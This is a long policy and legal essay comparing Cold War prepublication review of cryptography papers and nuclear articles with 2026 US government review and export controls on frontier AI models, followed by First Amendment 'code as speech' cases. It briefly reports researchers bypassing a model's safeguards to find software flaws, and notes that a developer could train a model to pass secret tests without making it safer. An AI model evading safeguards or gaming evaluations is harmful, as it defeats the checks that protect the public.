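3. The NSA returns each paper promptly and explains, "to the extent feasible", any change, deletion or delay it wants.
4. An author who disagrees can ask for a review by five people, two of whom the NSA's director appoints and three the president's science adviser.
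5. The author and the journal decide whether to comply.

Unlike a former CIA officer, an author who heard nothing could publish.

Davida was the only member of the group to dissent. He argued that nobody could easily separate basic research from knowledge useful in real code systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary. His fears had some basis, since Pierce reports that the NSA threatened to enforce stricter laws when it thought too few researchers were cooperating.

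The NSA objected to few of the papers it reviewed. By 1982 it had handled about 46 and raised concerns about two, and it settled both cases with the authors. By 1984 researchers had submitted about 200, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Defending Secrets, Sharing Data* (1987). The NSA challenged nine, of which the authors changed six and withdrew three.

Pierce nonetheless called the scheme a failure, quoting a 1982 book that described it as "all but officially ignored". The number of submissions makes this hard to believe. Wallerstein put the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so even if the field was growing, the 200 papers submitted by 1984 must have been a large share. The ACM reported in 1994 that the two-year trial was still running, and that researchers did not feel the NSA had imposed on them. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography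 Policy* (1996) also found no lasting harm to research, though it relied on the ACM for this.

The scheme survived but became less important. By the 1990s the main disputes were over encryption products, which the government tried to influence through export licences and technical standards. Reviewing academic papers gave the NSA no control over what companies sold.

Voluntary review probably lasted because the NSA asked for little and explained its requests. The NSF had also agreed in 1977 to send cryptography grant proposals to the NSA, but said it would not accept objections without reasons. By contrast, at a 1982 optical engineering conference in San Diego, federal departments threatened to use the arms export rules and forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers. After several years of controversy over such restrictions, President Reagan directed in 1985 that fundamental research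 should remain unrestricted as far as possible, though he left the export laws in place.

Wartime press censorship offers similar evidence. Pierce notes that publications generally followed a voluntary code during the Second World War, when the government issued a narrow list of the types of military information to leave out. The First World War's voluntary system largely failed because publications that had not joined printed the information.

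Cryptography was also an unusually easy field to review. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and the NSA understood their work well. Wallerstein warned that other fields lacked these advantages. Few companies build the most capable AI models, which should make review easier. But testers have to look for dangers in subjects as different as software security and biology, and no single agency is likely to know them all as well as the NSA knew cryptography.

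The NSA was never fully satisfied. Journals were considering papers while the agency reviewed them, and it worried that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published before it finished its review. A low rate of objections could not remove this worry, since a single paper might do most of the damage. Officials reviewing AI models could make the same argument for compulsory review even after years of finding no problems.

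The government could also get outsiders to sign an agreement by paying for their research. In 1980 the NSA offered to fund the cryptographic part of a project by Leonard Adleman, who feared that it would then classify his work. The White House decided that the NSA and the NSF would both fund cryptography. The NSF gave Adleman a grant, but required him to submit any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them while the government reviewed them. If the review took longer than sixty days, he could publish, whereas the CIA could still hold up publication after missing its deadline. MIT objected to the same terms for Ronald Rivest and negotiated different wording, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA.

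### The hydrogen bomb article

For nuclear weapons, the government already had a law that covered outsiders. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person works it out without access to government files.

Publishers had sometimes cooperated. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb in *Scientific American*, which reluctantly made changes and burned 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly, fought a similar demand in court. The magazine wanted to challenge the secrecy around nuclear weapons, and Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used publicly available sources to write an article for it about the bomb's design.

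Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on March 9, after hearing from both sides, and issued a preliminary injunction on March 28. Morland and the editors had refused security clearances because the required secrecy agreements could have restricted their later writing, so they missed the closed hearings. Their lawyers attended but could not tell them what the government had said.

Warren applied a test from the Pentagon Papers case and found that publication threatened "direct, immediate, and irreparable harm", according to LexPlug's summary, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*. He thought the government had a stronger case than in 1971. The Pentagon Papers were a history of past events, and Congress had not authorised an injunction against publishing them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act specifically covered weapon design. He also reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would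 seriously damage free speech, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

This comparison favours the government whenever the feared harm is large enough, even if it is very unlikely. Officials could use it to defend an order against an AI model that they thought might help someone cause mass deaths. They would find it harder to rely on the rest of Warren's reasoning without a law that covered AI models as specifically as the Atomic Energy Act covered weapon design.

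While the magazine's appeal was pending, a Wisconsin newspaper published similar information in September 1979. The government then abandoned the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its November cover story. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, writes that Warren's opinion still provides precedent. That precedent is weak, because the opinion was one trial judge's preliminary ruling and no higher court decided whether it was right.

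### When someone else can publish the same thing

Marchetti could not repeat press reports because a former official who repeated a rumour might confirm it. That worry is much weaker for technical work. A competent reader can often check a result without trusting the author, so suppressing one version protects little once another is public.

The number of people who could reach the same result also matters. Usually only insiders know the name of a CIA source, and most of them have signed secrecy agreements, so the agency can keep the name secret by restraining them. But anyone with enough training might rediscover a mathematical method. The government can stop only the researchers it knows about, and it often knows about them because they came forward. For example, Davida's foundation had applied for a patent, and *The Progressive* had sent Morland's article to the government before publication.

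AI models have features of both kinds of secret. Another company is very unlikely to produce the same weights by chance, so a developer that protects its servers can keep a particular model out of circulation. But a rival, including a foreign developer that releases its weights openly, could train a different model with the same dangerous capability. Blocking one company's release would then delay the capability only until the rival caught up.

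### Did the delays help?

Arguably, these restraints were meant to delay publication, and even a short delay was valuable. Governments use coding equipment for decades, so persuading an author not to publish could have let the NSA read foreign messages for years longer. The three papers that authors had withdrawn by 1984 are the most likely examples. If one of them would have led a foreign government to change its codes, the public would probably never learn that withdrawing it had helped.

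The two compulsory restraints with the most publicity achieved less. The order against Davida lasted eight weeks and covered work that had probably already circulated. The injunction against *The Progressive* lasted about six months, which is short compared with the time a country needs to build a hydrogen bomb, and it attracted far more attention to the article than a small magazine could have alone. Inman later thought he should have been less concerned about Hellman's research. In an interview quoted in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), he said he would have been more interested in how quickly the new code systems could become available.

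A delay is more useful if someone can reduce the danger in the meantime. If a new AI model can find flaws in widely used software, delaying its release by even a few weeks may give companies time to fix them. The six-month delay of Morland's article gave no one a similar chance to make hydrogen bombs less dangerous.

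## The US government's review of AI models in 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, aimed to give defenders this kind of time. In April the AI developer Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. The order invited developers to share such models first with the government and then with selected organisations, which could use them to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. Developers were free to decline. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models worldwide.

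### The order, clause by clause

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the review. Section 3(a) required them to create a classified benchmark to test models' cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, would decide how capable a model had to be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies would share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer would have no right to see how its own model scored.

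The NSA knows this field well, as it knew cryptography in the 1970s, but it also uses such models itself. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) noted that the NSA kept using Mythos while the administration opposed wider civilian access.

The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. CAISI also tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a model dangerous only in that way would not meet the order's definition.

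Under section 3(b), agencies had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners. S&P Global (2026) mistakenly described them as coming before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners may have a model before the public gets it, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

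Section 3 does not require officials to decide within the 30 days, or the developer to wait for a decision. On paper, a developer who hears nothing may release the model, unlike a former CIA officer, who must wait for approval before publishing.

Section 3(c) disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the disclaimer applies only to "this section", and section 5(a) preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. The Commerce Department's later demand for a licence was therefore consistent with the order's wording, although it undercut the assurance developers had probably taken from the disclaimer.

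Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not sue under the order if officials kept a model too long, let its details leak or made participation compulsory. Presidents routinely include such a clause in their orders.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract hackers.

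### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The dates below come from Anthropic's posts and press reports.

| Date | Event |
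|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models |
| June 12 | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requires a licence for access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdraws both models for all users |
| June 14 | More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the government to lift the restrictions |
| June 15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department |
| June 23 | Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sues the government |
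| June 26 | Lutnick allows listed organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5 |
| June 30 | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns for users worldwide |

Lutnick's first letter was an is-informed letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. It covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane, which represented Legion, wrote in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing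 the models for dangers.

In its June 12 post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, the UK institute and private groups. An anonymous person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release, but Anthropic's post mentions only the testing. If the source is right, one group of officials cleared Fable 5 and another then stopped it, as happened with Shaffer's and Bolton's books.

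The controls came off in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reported. His letter of June 30 lifted the remaining controls and set out three commitments that Anthropic had made:

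- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases
- to tell the government about malicious activity

The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane pointed out that the department's letter contained no criteria for doing so and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

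In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, sharing information about successful attempts to bypass those safeguards, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments brought Anthropic closer to the position of an official who has signed a secrecy agreement. But the published terms require Anthropic to share models, not to wait for approval before release, and it made the commitments while its main product was under government control.

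### The government's reasons and Anthropic's

The government's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. In public, officials and their allies instead cited a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, called the bypass a serious danger that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

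Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the bypass was narrow and exposed minor flaws. It then tested other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if every company had to withdraw a model over such a finding, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

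Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion. But it named the models it had compared, so outside experts could check its results, and the cybersecurity executives who signed the June 14 letter supported it. The government published no evidence. Officials could still reasonably worry on June 12 that a bypass for one task might work for others, because by Anthropic's account the underlying model could hack better than all but the most skilled people. That worry could justify a pause of a few days while experts investigated, but it is a weaker reason for keeping Fable 5 offline until the end of the month.

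The restriction also did not match the publicly stated danger. Americans could use the bypass as easily as foreigners could, so a limit on foreign nationals made sense only as protection against foreign spies. The limit addressed the bypass only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

Anthropic addressed the problem by training a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the new classifier stops the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Users had no say in this change, which resembles Wald's complaint that nobody weighed the public's interest when the CIA cut a manuscript.

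Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, the finding of the government's own testers undermined the case for the withdrawal. But this is Anthropic's account, which is weaker evidence than a published CAISI report would be.

Some commentators suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. A judge ruled in August that the administration had acted unlawfully in that dispute, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on models with comparable abilities. Hostility to Anthropic may explain why the government acted so abruptly, but it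 does not explain the whole policy, because Lutnick lifted the restrictions in less than three weeks and the White House also asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to restrict a release that month.

### Is using a model an export?

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when an export might reach a military intelligence user in certain countries.

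The department has often used is-informed letters to stop chip sales to particular buyers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, but it had never issued one so broad. Critics had two main objections to this letter.

They argued, first, that someone who uses a model over the internet does not receive an export. The rules treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, while its weights, architecture and code stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members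 thought existing law did not cover it.

The second objection was that the letter covered too many countries. The military intelligence regulation applies to a list that includes China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to every foreign national, so even a Canadian programmer needed a licence.

Supporters of the letter have some answers. Rozenshtein, who called the legal authority plausible, pointed out that the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A model's instructions for a cyberattack, which the user does receive, might meet that definition. The department could also argue that access lets a rival copy the model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts both arguments. The letter restricted the models themselves,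 not particular answers. The rules also do not treat giving a foreigner the version of a program that computers run as this kind of export, even though people can sometimes work out the source code from it.

The critics have the better reading of the rules, at least for models that customers use through an API. Export law applies more easily to model weights, because handing them over transfers the technology itself. It could therefore apply more naturally to an open-weight release than it did to Fable 5, although the rules exempt some widely distributed software.

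Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an is-informed letter. When a committee member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to CAISI, another part of the department.

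Fallon's book had to wait for several agencies. Anthropic had the opposite problem, because one department could act within hours without needing any other agency to agree that the evidence was good enough.

### Why no court ruled on the letter

Anthropic complied with the letter instead of challenging it in court, called the episode a misunderstanding, and negotiated. It also said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

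Legion LegalTech, a company in San Jose, California, that makes software for lawyers, did sue. It relied on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada, so the letter applied to them directly. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington, D.C., to cancel the restrictions. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that a model's output might count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

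The government lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case before the court ruled. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains open. A company under such an order has good reason to settle quickly because its model loses value every week. Once it settles, its customers have nothing left to sue about.

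A court might not have answered them anyway. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, federal agencies normally have to consult the public before making rules, and judges can overturn decisions that are arbitrary or poorly explained, but the U.S. Code exempts most export control decisions from these requirements. Moloney (2025) criticised the same bureau's blacklist of foreign companies for its lack of transparency, long delays and limited court review.

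That leaves two kinds of claim. The first is that the department acted *ultra vires*, meaning entirely outside its legal powers. This is difficult to win because courts generally require a plain violation of the law, not just a debatable reading of it. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made this argument after the department blacklisted it over alleged forced labour, but the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022).

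A company can also bring a constitutional claim. Lawfare pointed out, in discussing a different statute, that courts can hear such claims even when a law broadly limits court review, unless Congress has clearly ruled them out. A developer might therefore do better to argue that the government violated its freedom of speech or denied it a fair process than to dispute the definition of an export.

McGehee lost his lawsuit, but the CIA had to justify its cuts to a judge. A developer that challenged an export letter might get less review than that, even though, unlike McGehee, it had made no promise to the government.

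### GPT-5.6, one customer at a time

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to the public in late June. The White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked it to start with a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period".

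The preview began on June 26, the day Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported about 20 partners. On July 8 the administration cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The public therefore waited about two weeks, a much shorter delay than for most contested manuscripts.

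OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. In its launch post, OpenAI wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, developers and businesses. Altman called the limited launch "bad news".

Approving individual customers gave officials a power that manuscript reviewers do not have, since the CIA can delete passages from a book but can't choose who buys it. Early access to a powerful model can be valuable, so officials who approve customers can help one company and hold back its competitor. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research group, imagined the administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not to the Democratic one. It offered no evidence that officials had favoured anyone, but without a published list of approved customers or rules for selecting them, outsiders could not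 easily check.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework around August 1, the deadline in the order, but did not publish it. More than two months later, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

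Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. In its complaint, the group called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, and the group narrowed its request to four kinds of records: the framework, the terms for joining a government clearinghouse on software flaws, documents identifying the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the scheme.

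On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. It had to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list:

| Record | Pages | Government's main grounds for secrecy |
|---|---:|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, a cybersecurity law, internal deliberation |
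| Draft of an executive order on AI security, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation, legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies about approved partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, confidential business information |

The only record the government identified about its legal authority was the draft order, which included a discussion with Justice Department lawyers. The scheme may still have a legal basis, since a truly voluntary arrangement needs very little, but it needs more if companies cannot refuse.

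The messages also show that the government was approving partners for at least 12 weeks. The last message came ten weeks after the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, so officials were probably dealing with newer models by then. But the list doesn't name any models, and some messages may concern partners for Mythos 5. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret.

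There are reasons to keep some of this secret. A developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them without making it safer, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks worry the NSA. The partner lists also come from companies' confidential customer records. These reasons do not apply to basic procedure, such as how long a review lasts, who decides, and whether a developer can appeal. The CIA publishes such rules for authors.

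The framework also appears to leave out open models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), written for Protect Democracy, says that the framework covers certain models whose developers do not release their code publicly. If this is right, the government reviews the releases that a developer can most easily reverse but not open releases, which nobody can recall. Officials may have thought that few open-weight models were capable enough to matter, or that their developers would not cooperate. Either explanation would become less convincing as open-weight models improved.

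### When a voluntary scheme becomes coercive

Supporters of the framework can point out that section 3(c) rules out compulsory licensing and that no law forces a developer to take part. Courts have not always accepted this kind of argument. The main precedent is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban a book or punish anyone, but in its notices it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers visited to ask what distributors had done in response, and one distributor stopped selling the listed books.

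The state argued that the commission was only giving advice. The justices looked "through forms to the substance" and found a system of prior restraint without any of the necessary safeguards. Distributors got no hearing before a title went on the list, and no judge reviewed the commission's choices.

The Court returned to the issue in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The gun rights group alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously let the lawsuit continue. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use their powers to punish or suppress its speech. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, judges can consider the official's words and tone, the official's power over the listener,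 whether the listener understood the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences.

Several of these factors suggest that the AI reviews are coercive. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. He was referring to consequences, and he had used those tools a month earlier. Lawyers' doubts about the bureau's authority matter little, because a developer could lose weeks of sales before a judge ruled on it. Spencer Fane called the framework "coercive in practice", though the firm's lawyers had just represented Legion against the government.

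OpenAI's conduct is more ambiguous. The Center for American Progress argued that the company must have noticed what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and it very likely did. But Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had its own reasons to cooperate, since it sells to the government and would suffer if criminals misused its model. A judge would want to know what officials told the company in private. The withheld records might not show that, because Protect Democracy did not ask for all the correspondence.

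The two precedents also differ from the AI reviews in what officials objected to. The Rhode Island commission objected to what the books said, and Vullo allegedly objected to the National Rifle Association's views. Officials who delay a model because it can break into computers are not obviously objecting to any message. *Vullo* would fit much better if officials demanded changes to a model's political answers as a condition of release. The Center for American Progress fears this but does not claim it has happened.

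Someone other than the developer could sue. In *Bantam Books*, the commission sent its notices to distributors, but the plaintiffs were publishers. Customers kept off a list of trusted partners might try to do the same, although they would be seeking access to someone else's model, while the publishers were defending their own books. Section 5(c) of the order would not stop such a case, since it only prevents people from claiming rights under the order itself. Whoever sued would still have to persuade a judge that the First Amendment protects the release of a model.

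## Encryption code, gun files and model weights as speech

A licence requirement is a prior restraint only if it restricts speech. A memoir is clearly speech, but an AI model is partly a machine. According to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026), it was still unclear in October 2026 whether weights counted as speech.

The closest precedents concern encryption programs, a program that unlocks DVDs, and designs for 3D-printed guns. In each dispute, officials or film studios objected to what a file could do, while its publisher complained of censorship.

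### Bernstein's encryption program

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper describing it. Export rules then treated encryption much like a weapon, so he had to ask the State Department, which refused permission for both. He sued, represented by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

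Bernstein wanted to publish source code, the text that programmers write and read. A computer cannot run it until another program translates it into object code, the ones and zeros that the machine executes. The trial judge thought both kinds of code were speech.

In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein on narrower grounds. The evidence showed that cryptographers used source code to express ideas precisely, test them and let colleagues check them, much as mathematicians use equations. The panel took no position on object code. The government argued that it was restricting only what the program could do, but the majority replied that programmers also write source code for people to read. The dissenting judge saw source code as a "building tool" whose ultimate purpose was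 to encrypt messages.

The panel then held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. Bernstein did not have to prove that officials had abused their discretion.

The majority based this result on *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), about a city whose mayor could refuse permits for newspaper vending boxes. Although a vending box is not speech, the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge the permit law itself because the law had "a close enough nexus to expression" for officials to use it as censorship.

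This reasoning could help an AI developer even if weights are only a tool. People use language models to write and find information, so officials with no fixed criteria could punish a developer for its model's political answers. The government could reply that the *Lakewood* justices did not object to ordinary permits, such as building permits, which officials can rarely use to censor anyone.

The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, but never issued another. According to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024), the State Department settled and let Bernstein post the paper and the code. The Third Circuit wrote in 2026 that the rehearing had become moot. Either way, the opinion binds no court. Judges still cite its reasoning, and technology companies and activists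 often reduce it to the slogan "code is speech", which goes further than the panel did.

### Code that both says and does something

Peter Junger, a law professor, challenged the same export rules because he wanted to post encryption source code he had written to show how computers work. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, which includes Ohio and Michigan, held that the First Amendment protects source code in general because it is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about ...". The court did not examine how people used such code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.

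The judges considered what the code could do only when deciding how strictly to review the licensing rules. They chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the rules would pass. Under *Junger*, the government has to justify restricting source code, but courts can still uphold the restriction.

In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios had sued a man who posted a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs, in both source and object code. The Second Circuit, in New York, distinguished three audiences for a programmer's code:

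- **A computer.** Commands to a machine are never speech.
- **Someone using the program.** The code may or may not be speech. In an earlier case, the court had denied protection to trading software designed to make customers act without using their own judgment.
- **Another programmer.** The court presumed that both source code and object code were speech, because a programmer can learn from them.

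The Second Circuit also applied intermediate scrutiny and ruled for the studios. It reasoned that the copyright law restricted the program because of its "capacity to instruct a computer" to unlock a film, not because of anything programmers might learn from it.

*Corley* helps open-weight developers somewhat, because it protected a form of code that few people can read. But it also shows how a government could restrict weights even if they are speech, by basing the restriction on what the weights enable a computer to do. Congress had banned trafficking in programs like the one in the case outright, so the judges did not have to consider a licensing office's discretion.

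### The Third Circuit and the gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. One file is for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. In July 2018, New Jersey's attorney general ordered the company to stop publishing such files for the state's residents. That November, the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions for printing a gun, unless the recipient was a registered or licensed manufacturer. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, sued.

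In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against Defense Distributed on February 12, 2026. The company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), its request for Supreme Court review, includes the full opinion.

Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that computer code can be speech, but that judges cannot assume it is, because code is "inherently functional". Anyone who wants First Amendment protection must show that the law restricts a use of the code that communicates ideas. She told courts to consider five things:

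1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
2. How the writer or user interacts with it.
3. Who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine.
4. Whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both.
5. What it communicates, if anything.

Krause did not explain how to weigh these factors against one another.

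Krause rejected *Junger* because she thought its musical analogy failed. Playing or composing music is always expressive, but some code only carries out a task. She also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who noted that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob one. If everything that conveys information about itself were speech, almost any conduct would qualify. She added that laws against spreading viruses and ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional.

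Under the Sixth Circuit's rule in *Junger*, a government could still ban ransomware by showing that the ban passes intermediate scrutiny. The Sixth and Third Circuits mainly disagree about who has to prove something first. In the Sixth Circuit, a publisher of source code can make the government justify its restriction. In the Third Circuit, the publisher must first show that the code communicates something, and if it can't, the First Amendment does not require the government to justify the restriction.

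Defense Distributed also argued that its files were information, and that information is speech. Krause compared code to aeronautical charts, which the Ninth Circuit had described in 1991 as technical tools, more like a compass than a book. A chart contains facts, but a pilot relies on it to fly.

Gun-control lawyers at Everytown Law welcomed the ruling in *In Groundbreaking Decision Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), but the title overstates what the court decided. The panel did not decide whether the gun files were speech. In its complaint, the company had listed file formats and claimed that every file had "technical, scientific, artistic, and political" value, but it had not explained which files the law covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add these details.

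The panel therefore did not consider prior restraint or choose a level of scrutiny. A developer with a more detailed complaint could still win under the same test. Krause also acknowledged that design files might not fit the categories of source code and object code. Model weights are also hard to classify, because they are numbers that a program uses rather than code that someone wrote.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

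Defense Distributed filed its petition, No. 26-184, on August 10, 2026, asking the justices two questions. The first is which court should have heard the case, because the Fifth Circuit ruled that it should not have left Texas, but a New Jersey judge refused to send it back. The second is whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates with people, or only code whose publisher offers further proof that it is expressive.

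Defense Distributed argued that judges should first accept that code is speech and then consider what it does. The Supreme Court takes this approach to threats and incitement, accepting that they are speech and asking when the government may punish them. The company also objected that the Third Circuit's test requires publishers to explain unfamiliar technology in expert detail before they can gather evidence. Two weeks after the ruling, in *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, a federal trial judge in Florida adopted the test and denied a publisher temporary relief because its complaint lacked the necessary facts.

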